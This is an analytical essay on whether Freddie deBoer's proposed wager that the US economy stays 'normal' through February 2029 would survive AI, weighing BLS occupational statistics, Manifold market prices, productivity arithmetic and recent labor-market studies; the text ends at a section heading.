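The survey covers about 830 occupations, because it leaves out the military and merges some similar jobs. Its technical note calls these 830 "occupational categories", almost exactly deBoer's phrase, which supports the Manifold trader who thought the term was narrow. But BLS doesn't use the word "category" consistently, since its FAQ for the same survey also mentions "the appropriate major group category".

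DeBoer's other conditions don't settle whether he meant major occupational groups or narrower occupations. His limit on computer and mathematical wages covers a major group, but he also named lawyers and accountants, which are much narrower categories. The best evidence that he meant the major groups is that he put this condition next to unemployment and labor force participation, and that every other limit on his list describes a national upheaval. He may not have thought about it. The literal wording still favors the narrow reading, and people often interpret an unclear term against whoever wrote it.

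Halving the number of computer programmer jobs would eliminate about 46,000, or 0.03% of all jobs. Halving the whole computer and mathematical group would eliminate 2.6 million. Even if none of those people found other work, unemployment would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points, and the loss wouldn't necessarily break any of deBoer's other limits. So on the broad reading, this condition is still one of his more sensitive tests of white-collar automation.

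### How often does an occupation lose half its jobs?

Employment in one major occupational group, personal care and service, has come close to halving, mostly because jobs were reclassified. The 2018 revision of the classification moved more than two million personal care aides into healthcare support, and personal care and service shrank by about two fifths between the May 2018 and May 2019 estimates. The pandemic then brought its three-year loss to around half. A trader on Manifold argued that BLS projections are unreliable because BLS had expected employment in healthcare support to grow by 23% between 2014 and 2024, and it grew by 88%. Much of that difference came from the reclassification.

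DeBoer probably doesn't need to worry about another revision of this kind. The next is due in 2028, and BLS takes years to work a new classification into its survey.

With the detailed occupations, the main problem is how many there are. Suppose each of the 830 has only a one in a thousand chance of losing half its jobs by the deadline, and that their fortunes are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

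1 − 0.999^830 = 0.56, or 56%.

If the chance for each were one in ten thousand, the total would be only 8%. DeBoer's position therefore depends on a very small probability that nobody in the debate had measured. One Manifold trader was "pretty sure" that such a fall had happened several times in quiet periods, but didn't want to do the research. Another thought a 50% fall in three years sounded like a pretty crazy disruption.

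Past cases are hard to count, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) advises against using this survey to follow occupations over time. According to its history of the survey, *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, BLS phased in new classifications in 2010–12 and 2019–21 and changed its estimation method in 2021. Since 2010, only the estimates for 2012 to 2018 and from 2021 onward use a single version of the classification, and BLS still merged some occupations in 2017. In most recent three-year comparisons, an occupation that seems to have halved may therefore only have been reclassified.

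May 2022 to May 2025 is one of the better periods, and it contains a case that nobody would have predicted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2023) counted 42,890 legislators in May 2022. The 2025 table has no line for them, but they are the only "top executives" apart from chief executives and general managers, so subtraction gives the number:

3,720,520 − 204,350 − 3,503,020 = 13,150.

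This is a fall of 69% in exactly three years. A change in how BLS or local governments count elected officials, many of whom work part-time for little pay, is a more likely explanation than two thirds of America's legislators losing their seats. If the same thing happened during the wager, Alexander could cite the figures and claim he had won, and deBoer could reply that BLS had not published a separate figure for the category.

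One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that a detailed occupation can lose most of its recorded jobs without AI, a recession or any visible change in the world. This is most likely in the smallest occupations, because their estimates rest on so few employers. BLS counted 2,030 mathematicians, 1,480 agricultural engineers and 310 farm labor contractors in May 2025. If the number of farm labor contractors fell to 155, deBoer would lose $5,000 on the strictest reading of his terms.

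### Which jobs might AI halve?

An occupation has to shrink by about 21% a year to lose half its jobs in three years. Few shrink that fast, even among those with the worst prospects. Word processors and typists are usually at the bottom of BLS's ten-year projections, with an expected loss of a little over a third of their jobs over the decade.

Computer programmers come closer than most occupations. BLS counted about 200,000 of them in May 2019, about 133,000 in May 2022 and 92,230 in May 2025. Their number fell by about a third in the first three years, before ChatGPT existed, and by about 31% in the next three. Some of this decline is relabeling, because employers increasingly call the same people software developers, and BLS counted nearly 1.7 million of those in 2025. AI that writes most of the code at leading laboratories could speed up both the job losses and the relabeling, which would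 have the same effect on this condition.

Telemarketing had more than 200,000 jobs in the mid-2010s and fewer than 100,000 by 2023. AI voice systems might take over this kind of work quickly, but the number of jobs took more than three years to halve last time.

The traders' favorite example was interpreters and translators, which one trader called "already very vulnerable to ai". Employment in the occupation did not fall between May 2023 and May 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists 51,560 jobs, and WageDex, a site that republishes the agency's data, lists 52,060 for May 2025. But median pay rose by only 16% between May 2019 and May 2025, while prices rose by about 25%.

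Freelancers may have done even worse, but the employer survey leaves them out. Slator, a language-industry publication, reports that BLS estimated about 78,300 jobs in the occupation in 2023, 32% of them self-employed. About 25,000 translators and interpreters could therefore lose all their work without changing the survey's count. The occupation also includes sign language interpreters and people who interpret in schools and hospitals. A school that uses software to translate letters home may still want a human interpreter at a meeting with a deaf parent.

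Similarly, employers had about 50,000 writers and authors on staff in 2023, but most people in the occupation work for themselves. A freelancer who used to write product descriptions for $50 each and now gets no commissions was never in the survey. A recorded collapse is more likely among proofreaders, because employers have fewer than 10,000 of them and AI already does much of their work.

### What the survey could show by the closing day

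Even a real collapse in employment might not appear in the data in time. BLS runs its OEWS survey every May and November and combines six rounds, or three years of data, to get reliable figures for small occupations. It warns that sudden changes in employment "will show up in the OEWS estimates only gradually."

The newest results available on 14 February 2029 will probably be those for May 2027, which will combine the survey rounds of November 2024, May 2025, November 2025, May 2026, November 2026 and May 2027. BLS conducted the first three before deBoer made his offer. If each round counted equally, an occupation that vanished the day after the offer would appear to have lost only about half its jobs.

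The smoothing is weaker when a whole industry shrinks, because BLS adjusts its totals to match current employment records for each industry. If telemarketing firms closed, the estimates would reflect that fairly quickly. But if banks kept their other staff and replaced their programmers with software, the older survey rounds would still include those programmers.

The starting point is also unclear, because BLS has no estimate for February 2026. If the two men used May 2025 as the baseline, the comparison would cover two years. If they used May 2026, it would cover one year, and the two estimates would share four of their six survey rounds. An occupation that disappeared after May 2026 would then appear to have shrunk by only about a third.

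On the data available at the deadline, AI is very unlikely to break this condition through actual job losses. DeBoer's remaining risk comes mainly from tiny occupations and odd changes in the count, which have the least to do with his argument.

Alexander would do better with one of two alternatives. BLS also publishes yearly averages by occupation from its survey of households, usually early in the following year, so the 2028 averages could be out by the deadline. They include the self-employed and don't mix in answers from earlier years. But the household survey is much smaller, and an occupation of 50,000 people might be represented by a couple of dozen respondents in a given month, so false alarms would be common. He could instead propose waiting until spring 2030 for the May 2029 employer estimates, which will use only survey rounds that BLS conducts after the offer. But deBoer promised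 to settle on the closing day, so he could reasonably refuse to wait.

### What traders and Kling thought

Manifold's traders bet with play money called mana. On 18 February 2026, the probability of deBoer winning was 60% in Manifold's market on his whole list, which had 153 traders. Five days later it was 61%, with 182 traders.

In a companion market, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal" in each of the following*, people bet on each condition separately. On 19 April, the occupational condition had the lowest price of the seventeen, at 71%, followed by productivity at 78%. The other fifteen ranged from 85% to 92%, with the Gini coefficient and programmers' wages at the top. Prices had barely changed since March, and only one more person had traded, so these figures reflect early opinion more than an updated forecast.

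Kling also gave deBoer "about a 60 percent chance" in February, but the agreement with Manifold may be misleading. Kling first warned that a tiny sub-category could lose deBoer the bet, then began his estimate with "Otherwise", which suggests he was setting that problem aside. If so, his figure for all seventeen conditions would be lower. Multiplying his 60% by Manifold's 71% for the occupational condition, as if the two were independent, gives 43%. Kling didn't explain his number, and 60% for the other sixteen conditions seems low given how far the economy is from most of the limits.

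### Can all those prices be right?

DeBoer needs every condition to hold, so his chance of winning is a joint probability. If the conditions were independent, it would be the product of the seventeen April prices:

0.92² × 0.91 × 0.89³ × 0.88 × 0.87⁵ × 0.86 × 0.85² × 0.78 × 0.71 = 0.082, or about 8%.

The conditions are not independent. A depression that pushed unemployment above 18% would probably also wreck share prices and profits, and an AI boom large enough to exceed the GDP ceiling would almost certainly exceed the productivity limit first. At the opposite extreme from independence, if the other conditions could fail only when the occupational one did, deBoer's chance of meeting all seventeen would be 71%. That is the maximum, because he can't be more likely to meet all the conditions than to meet the occupational one.

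The market on the whole list was at 61% in February, much nearer to 71% than to 8%. Taken at face value, the two sets of prices imply that the conditions would nearly always fail together. The chances of failure in the April prices add up to 2.3, which is the average number of conditions that would fail. If the chance of any failure is 39%, then in the cases where deBoer loses he would break, on average,

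2.3 / 0.39 = 5.9 conditions.

The more likely explanation is that many of the separate prices are too low. A few traders may have imagined a world in which AI either transforms the economy or ruins it, and half a dozen limits are crossed at once, but most traders' argument for betting against deBoer was that a single small occupation might shrink.

### Why the prices stop near 90%

The 92% price for the Gini coefficient implies an 8% chance that US income inequality will rise more in three years than it did in the previous 57. Hardly anyone believes that, but traders have little incentive to correct the price. A trader who was certain the condition would hold could buy at 92 and receive 100 in February 2029, a profit of 8.7% over almost three years, or about 3% a year. The same mana could earn more in a market that closes next month, and one trader wrote, "I don't do long-term bets".

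A buyer who wants a 10% annual return would pay at most about 76 for a sure bet that pays 100 in February 2029. Prices on distant events therefore tend to stall before they reach 100. Moving them the last few points ties up a lot of mana, while traders betting the other way risk little and can hope for a large payout. One early buyer in the companion market boasted that the market had "single-handedly" carried them to Manifold's Platinum rank. The quick profits came from moving the prices up to around 90%, and after that traders had little reason to keep buying.

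A small effect works in the opposite direction. Pessimists have less reason to bet that AI will destroy civilization, because if it does, nobody will enjoy the mana they won.

A rough correction is to assume that a near-certainty trades at 92% and divide the other prices by 0.92. This raises the occupational condition from 71% to about 77% and deBoer's overall chance from 61% to about 66%, which suggests that traders thought his chances were somewhat better than the price implied.

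### The traders' arguments

The highest detailed estimate of deBoer's chances on Manifold, 85–90%, came from a bot running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The bot wrote that the limits were "absurdly wide" and that most of them would break only in an unprecedented collapse. It rated productivity the tightest condition, but wrote that AI had not yet affected the official productivity figures. A human trader found it interesting that AI models consistently expressed doubt that AI would change life much within ten years.

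The bot's case for the limits it discussed is good. But it did not mention the occupational condition, so its estimate leaves out the largest risk. Another supporter of deBoer was bolder and more careful at once, putting the chance of failure at no more than one in a thousand for each condition "except for maybe the occupational categories one". If that is right, the other sixteen will all hold with a probability of at least

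0.999^16 = 0.984, or 98.4%,

and nearly everything depends on the last.

On the other side, one trader thought it "not unlikely" that at least one category would lose half its jobs, and called the limits on growth and productivity "not insane". Somebody left a standing order to bet 2,000 mana against deBoer if the price reached 66%, and offered to bet more on request. In a market this small, one such order can hold the price down for some time.

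Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that lists Alexander's own markets, showed one at 42% in June 2026 on whether US growth, unemployment or productivity would visibly break from its trend by 2028 in a way most economists attributed to AI. That condition is far easier to meet than those that would make deBoer lose. Unemployment of 7% might meet it, and so might three years of productivity growth at 4%. Yet the market on the wager implied a 39% chance that he would lose. The wager runs slightly longer and he can also lose for reasons unrelated to AI, but those differences seem too small to explain why the two probabilities are so close. The traders probably either saw a large risk that he would lose on the occupational condition or underestimated how wide his other limits are.

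### A rough estimate

The sixteen other conditions can fail because of an ordinary disaster or because of AI. None of the about 22 separate three-year periods since 1960 broke deBoer's limits on jobs, output, share prices or inflation. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of an event that has not yet happened, adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials. This puts the chance that an ordinary disaster breaks those limits at 1/24, or about 4%.

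The risk from AI is harder to estimate. Alexander's June forecasts implied at most a 4% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge work by the deadline. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts point to a higher figure, and a productivity boom could beat deBoer with less automation than that. But productivity is still growing far too slowly to break the three-year limit. Something like 8% seems fair for AI. The chance that all sixteen hold is then

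0.96 × 0.92 = 0.88, or 88%.

If "occupational category" means a major group, that is roughly deBoer's chance of winning, because a major group is very unlikely to halve unless the rest of the economy is in turmoil too. If it means any detailed occupation, however small, he is probably the underdog. His chance is then perhaps about 35%, allowing for the hundreds of occupations, the oddities in the count, and the smoothing that protects him. If the two readings are equally likely, his overall chance is about 62%, close to the market's price.

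DeBoer could have avoided most of this risk by setting a minimum size for the job categories. A reader of his newsletter suggested counting only those with at least a million jobs, and even a minimum of 50,000 would have excluded mathematicians, farm labor contractors and the legislators. By leaving the phrase undefined, he lowered his chance of winning from about 88% to about 62%. At $5,000 a side, each percentage point is worth $100, so this would have made the bet worth about $2,600 more to Alexander if he had accepted it.

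## Could AI advance enormously and leave these statistics normal?

It could, and over the past year it more or less has. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI agents could do real freelance projects at least as well as the freelancers who had been paid to do them. In October 2025 the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 41.3%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US productivity is still growing at an ordinary pace of about 2% a year.

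Normal statistics are therefore no sign that AI has stalled. They mostly reflect what earlier models could do, and for many projects those models were not worth using on their own. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes a fifth as much effort as doing the project, that the agent itself costs almost nothing, and that a human has to redo every failure from scratch. If *p* is the agent's success rate, the cost of trying AI first, as a fraction of the cost of just hiring the human, is

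0.2 + (1 − *p*).

At a success rate of 2.5%, this comes to 1.175, so trying AI first would have wasted money. At 41.3% it comes to 0.787, a saving of about 21%, and at 90% the saving would be 70%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real customers can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. But they show how a model can improve a great deal before it saves any money, and how the savings can then grow quickly.

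### More code, slightly more software

Programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work, so software is the best field for comparing what AI can do with the resulting output. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* estimates that 5% of new US code relied on AI in 2022 and 29% in early 2025.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. They studied autocomplete tools, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

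| Measure of activity | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but no increase in downloads or ratings during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them; the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, so it could miss some of the benefit.

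The explanation Demirer and colleagues favor is that people remain the weak link. Somebody has to decide what a program should do, review the code and release it, and faster coding doesn't speed up those steps. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one is a very poor replacement for the other. Take a simplified version of their model, in which code *C* and human effort *H* have equal weight in producing finished software *Y*:

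*Y* = (0.5 × *C*^−3 + 0.5 × *H*^−3)^(−1/3).

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If *C* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling the code raises *Y* to 1.21, and an infinite amount of code would raise it only to 1.26.

A company can do better than this if it tackles the later stages too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The firm measured output by the number of pull requests it accepted per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and the requests got bigger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

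It is less certain how much of the doubling came from AI, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily. To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and with co-workers' output in the same months. Their main estimate was a 46% gain. Two other methods put the gain at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard, but He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

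The firm got around the review bottleneck mostly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Each human reviewer still had about twice as many to review, and approved more of them without comment. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. But the study doesn't measure what the extra code was worth to the firm's customers, and the firm was an unusually favorable setting for AI because it didn't limit how much anyone could use.

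### From a capable model to a GDP figure

Most firms are not like that one. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), collects several estimates of AI use. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 20% of firms use AI. In a survey of households, more than 40% of employed people said they used it at work. The figures differ partly because large firms are more likely to use AI. Most users have so far confined it to one or two functions.

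How much AI has changed work can vary enormously between workplaces. In the discussion of Alexander's June forecasts, a technical lead at a software company wrote that the job had become almost unrecognizable in eighteen months. A state agency employee replied that nothing there had changed in that time. Another commenter, who worked close to the public sector, had access only to a government chatbot that could not act as an agent. While working from home, this person used Claude on a personal laptop to look at some public data and saved about half an hour.

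A rough calculation shows how far this kind of use is from deBoer's limit on productivity. Suppose 40% of workers use AI, each of them produces 15% more per hour, and everyone's work is equally valuable. Fifteen percent is the average gain in a study of customer support agents that SIEPR cites. National output per hour would then rise by

0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06, or 6%.

For the total to reach 20%, the same workers would have to produce 50% more per hour than they did in February 2026.

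Larger gains usually require a firm to reorganize, and electricity is the standard example of how long that can take. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in Manhattan in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David attributed much of the delay to the buildings. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one engine through a system of shafts and belts, so owners built on several floors and put each machine where a shaft could reach it. Many owners at first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out single-story factories around the flow of work. Owners had little reason to rebuild quickly while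 their old factories still worked well.

Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had bought computers but still needed new software, retrained staff and different ways of working, and the returns did not show up until the late 1990s. Measured productivity can even fall at first, because staff spend time reorganizing the firm instead of producing things it can sell.

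Regulation adds further delays in some fields. A licensed engineer has to sign the plans for a bridge even if excellent software drew them, and clients generally need a lawyer to represent them in court. Hospitals and banks have to satisfy regulators that a new system is safe, and someone has to be liable when it makes a mistake. A lawyer can still use AI to draft a contract in ten minutes, but these rules help keep the lawyer employed. They therefore do more to keep white-collar jobs within deBoer's limits than to keep productivity within his limit.

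Workers who save time may also just do something else with it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys about chatbots, covering 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, to Danish government records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations were promoting chatbots, and workers said they benefited. But two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out effects above 2%. Workers had taken on new tasks, such as overseeing what the AI produced. This is good evidence about chatbots, but in 2024 hardly anyone had an AI agent that could finish a project alone.

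GDP counts what people pay for, so it misses some benefits. Someone who used to pay a lawyer $300 for a simple will might now write one with a chatbot they already subscribe to. They are $300 better off, but if they spend the money on restaurant meals, total spending stays the same. Statisticians would record a gain only if they treated the chatbot as a cheaper supplier of the same will, which is hard to do. This applies less to AI that companies use. If a manufacturer spends less on lawyers and sells just as many products, the saving appears as higher profits or lower prices, and both eventually reach the statistics.

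### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

AI has already spread faster. Its use grew from almost no workers to more than 40% in under four years. A firm that already uses AI can often switch to a better model on the day it is released, without waiting for new equipment, whereas factory owners who wanted a better motor had to buy one.

More radically, AI might do the reorganizing itself. An AI agent can use a firm's existing software, write code to connect its systems, and explain the result to the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. Alexander made much the same point in June.

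At the firm that He and colleagues studied, old code held AI back much as old factory buildings had held back electricity. Developers' output rose by about 44% after AI adoption in code collections created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant. A good enough AI agent could rewrite the old code, though, so the firm would not have to wait for it to wear out. A new company can avoid the problem by building everything around AI from the start, but it then has to win customers from established firms.

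AI could also speed up its own development, so that several generations of improvement arrive before firms have finished adjusting to the first. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements suggesting that the pace has already increased. They track the length of task that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every seven months on average since 2019, but about every three months since 2024. It grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the slower rate and 16-fold at the faster one.

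It is less clear that better models speed up economic effects proportionally. In the GitHub study, autocomplete alone raised software releases by about 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%, so the effect on finished software is growing from a low base. He and colleagues tested whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after each of three major model releases and found no clear sign of it. The test was weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI by the last model release.

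AI that improves itself would have to be used outside the laboratory before it could affect deBoer's statistics. Its owners might keep the strongest models for their own research, as in *AI 2027*, or lack the computing power to serve everyone who wanted one. Even if agents could shorten a software project from a year to a week, they might still have to wait for a regulator's approval or a customer's signature. AI seems very likely to reach most workplaces faster than electricity or the PC did, but it is much harder to say whether it can reorganize a large part of them in the two years before the wager closes. AI can also help businesses adopt it, and no earlier technology offers a useful precedent for that.

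### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers have looked for early effects in "exposed" occupations, where AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks. Programming and customer service are exposed, but construction mostly isn't. An exposed worker may lose the job to AI or become much better at it, and exposure alone doesn't predict which will happen.

The best-known study is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses records from the payroll company ADP. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers each month and runs to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In less exposed occupations, employment of the same age group grew by about 10%. The young workers in exposed jobs are therefore

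1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19, or 19%

below where they would be if they had kept pace with the others. The same gap was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread loss of jobs. Young workers have fallen behind mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them, rather than dismissing more. One commenter on Alexander's forecasts said their company had stopped hiring junior engineers but would probably keep the ones it had, because firing people is so unpleasant.

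Employment has fallen most in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and is flat or rising in jobs where they mostly use it to help with a task. Base pay has barely changed, which is a good sign for deBoer's condition on programmers' wages.

*You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau paper, found a similar pattern in government records that match employees to their employers. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because hiring fell.

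European researchers report the same pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had dropped more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms'. The German ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) also reports falling employment among career starters in exposed occupations but stable employment overall.

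The share of young workers can fall, however, without their number falling. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) analyzed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They compared foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI with similar branches of other companies. The junior share of the workforce fell in the adopters' branches, but mostly because those branches had added senior staff. Total employment may have grown slightly.

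### Is AI the cause?

Few economists dispute that young people in occupations exposed to AI have had a bad few years. They disagree about how much of this AI caused, mainly because the timing makes it hard to tell. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back.

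Frank and colleagues make the strongest case that AI did not cause the rise in unemployment risk among exposed workers. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims up to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each major occupational group. The risk in groups exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release, when it should have accelerated if AI were the cause. When their model ignored interest rates, they found a large effect of AI exposure after the release, but that effect almost disappeared when they allowed exposed jobs to respond differently to interest rates.

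Frank and colleagues acknowledge that their claims data miss the young people whom firms did not hire, who are the focus of the other studies, because someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. They therefore also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the difference appeared before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates whose courses covered more of the material LLMs can handle had shorter job searches, which suggests that AI had not made their skills worthless.

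Remote work may also explain the drop in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), dates the drop to about six months before ChatGPT and thinks remote work is a more likely cause than AI. A new employee learns less from colleagues who are never in the office, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. OPB also cites a New York Fed analysis that linked graduates' unemployment to remote work and found that AI did not explain it.

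Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied to the interest-rate argument in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Their August revision answers it better by showing that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs, or adjust for remote work. Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for at most a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment.

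But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. According to SIEPR, when they added controls for other explanations, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. The later date fits what the models could do, since ChatGPT in early 2023 could not have replaced many junior programmers. Most likely, AI had little to do with the first part of the decline and more to do with the part since 2024.

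Other researchers find no effect, or only a small one, in broader measures. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among 22- to 25-year-olds with bachelor's degrees had not risen significantly in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market. This was true whether they compared it with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree, and it remained true when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less exposed to AI.

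These results and the ADP figures can both be true. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in sales isn't counted in AI-exposed employment, but isn't unemployed either. That is a loss for the graduate, but it would not count toward deBoer's unemployment condition.

The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes about a third of the increase in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. The paper considers other explanations, including fewer job openings and a shrinking manufacturing sector. Its estimate measures an association between unemployment and employers wanting different skills, not how many young people AI replaced.

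For the workforce as a whole, the evidence of stability is much more consistent. In late 2025, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* found that the mix of occupations had changed little in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the fifth least exposed.

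### What could show up by February 2029

Even if AI caused the entire gap among young workers, it would hardly affect deBoer's conditions, which count workers of all ages. If people aged 22 to 25 hold a tenth of the jobs in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall in their employment reduces the total by 1.9%. The gap widened by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach about 31% by the closing day. That would be miserable for people starting their careers, but it would reduce total employment in those occupations by only about 3%, and deBoer's limits allow falls of 35% and 45%.

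Firms that shrink by not hiring also shrink slowly. If every employer in professional and business services stopped recruiting newcomers in December 2026, and 10% of the industry's workers left each year, employment would be down about 20% by February 2029. If a recession like that of 2008–09 then eliminated a tenth of the remaining jobs, the total fall would be about 28%, and deBoer would still meet his condition. The condition would fail by the deadline only if employers dismissed very large numbers of experienced workers, which none of these studies has found happening.

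But a recession could make AI's effects appear more suddenly. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most of the routine office and factory jobs the US had lost since the 1980s disappeared during recessions, although the technology that replaced them had improved gradually. Employers who had put off layoffs in good years made them all at once, and many did not rehire afterwards. Firms now keeping staff they no longer strictly need might do the same.

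The data in these studies are too old to show how employers will respond to the models of late 2026. The Danish records end in December 2024, the unemployment claims in October 2025, the pull requests in April 2026 and the ADP payrolls in June. The model that completed 41.3% of the freelance projects came out in November, so none of these data could show firms replacing workers with it.

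## Would the result settle the disagreement?

DeBoer doubts that AI will fundamentally remake human life, and Alexander thinks it probably will, most likely in the 2030s. The seventeen conditions test whether the US economy looks roughly normal on one day in February 2029, which bears only indirectly on either belief. Alexander never accepted the bet, but the Manifold market on it will still have to resolve, and someone will surely treat the outcome as a verdict on AI. How fair that would be depends mostly on how deBoer wins or loses.

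### Losing to a war or to a small occupation

If China blockaded Taiwan in 2028, AI companies would run short of hardware, because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips. If the S&P 500 then fell to 65% below its starting level, deBoer would lose $5,000 even though AI had slowed down. His loss would not be evidence against his thesis or for Alexander's forecasts. The same would be true if he lost because a pandemic happened to peak at the deadline.

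Onlookers could try to infer the cause by looking at which limits had been broken. If AI were replacing workers, unemployment and output per hour should rise together, and output should keep growing while the jobs stay gone. Most disasters cut both output and jobs. But this check can also mislead, because US output per hour rose in spring 2020, partly because low-paid restaurant and hotel workers who lost their jobs were no longer counted in the average. It took time to see whether those jobs would come back, and most of deBoer's conditions apply on a single day.

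If the economy were otherwise normal but employers had cut half their proofreaders, AI might well be responsible. But deBoer would lose the bet over something he predicted, since he told his interviewers that he expects AI to eliminate some jobs. The result would only slightly support Alexander's view, because people who consider AI an ordinary technology also expect it to eliminate a few small occupations. If the occupation were farm labor contractors instead, the result would probably have nothing to do with AI.

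### Winning in a strange economy

One trader on Manifold raised the opposite problem, that deBoer would win the bet if growth fell just short of his limits, even though such growth would be unprecedented and so fit Alexander's view better.

If the US economy grew by 30% in three years, or about 9% a year, that would be well below what believers in an AI takeoff usually mean by explosive growth, which *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines as world output growing by more than 30% in a *single* year. But it would be faster than US growth in any three-year period since the Second World War. DeBoer's forecast that tomorrow will be more or less like today would be wrong, and Alexander would have been too cautious about the date.

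DeBoer would be unlikely to win in that economy, though. As with growth near his GDP ceiling, productivity would probably exceed his limit for it first, unless hours worked also rose by at least 8.3%. In a more realistic near miss, productivity would rise by 19% and hours by 1%, raising GDP by about 20%. DeBoer would win, even though productivity would have grown faster than in any other three years since records began in 1947.

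Unemployment of 17% works similarly. Suppose the rate rises to 17% from 4.4% in February 2026, while the labor force and the average working week stay the same. Total hours would fall by about 13%:

0.83 / 0.956 = 0.868.

If GDP had meanwhile grown by an ordinary 2% a year, output per hour would be up by roughly

1.061 / 0.868 = 1.22, or 22%,

and deBoer would lose on productivity. He could win with 17% unemployment only if GDP had grown by less than about 4% over the whole three years. That sounds more like a depression than like machines taking over the work, and it would tell onlookers little about either man's view of AI. The critics are right that deBoer could win in a very abnormal economy, but his productivity limit rules out most of the cases that would embarrass him.

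### Winning in 2029 and being wrong by 2033

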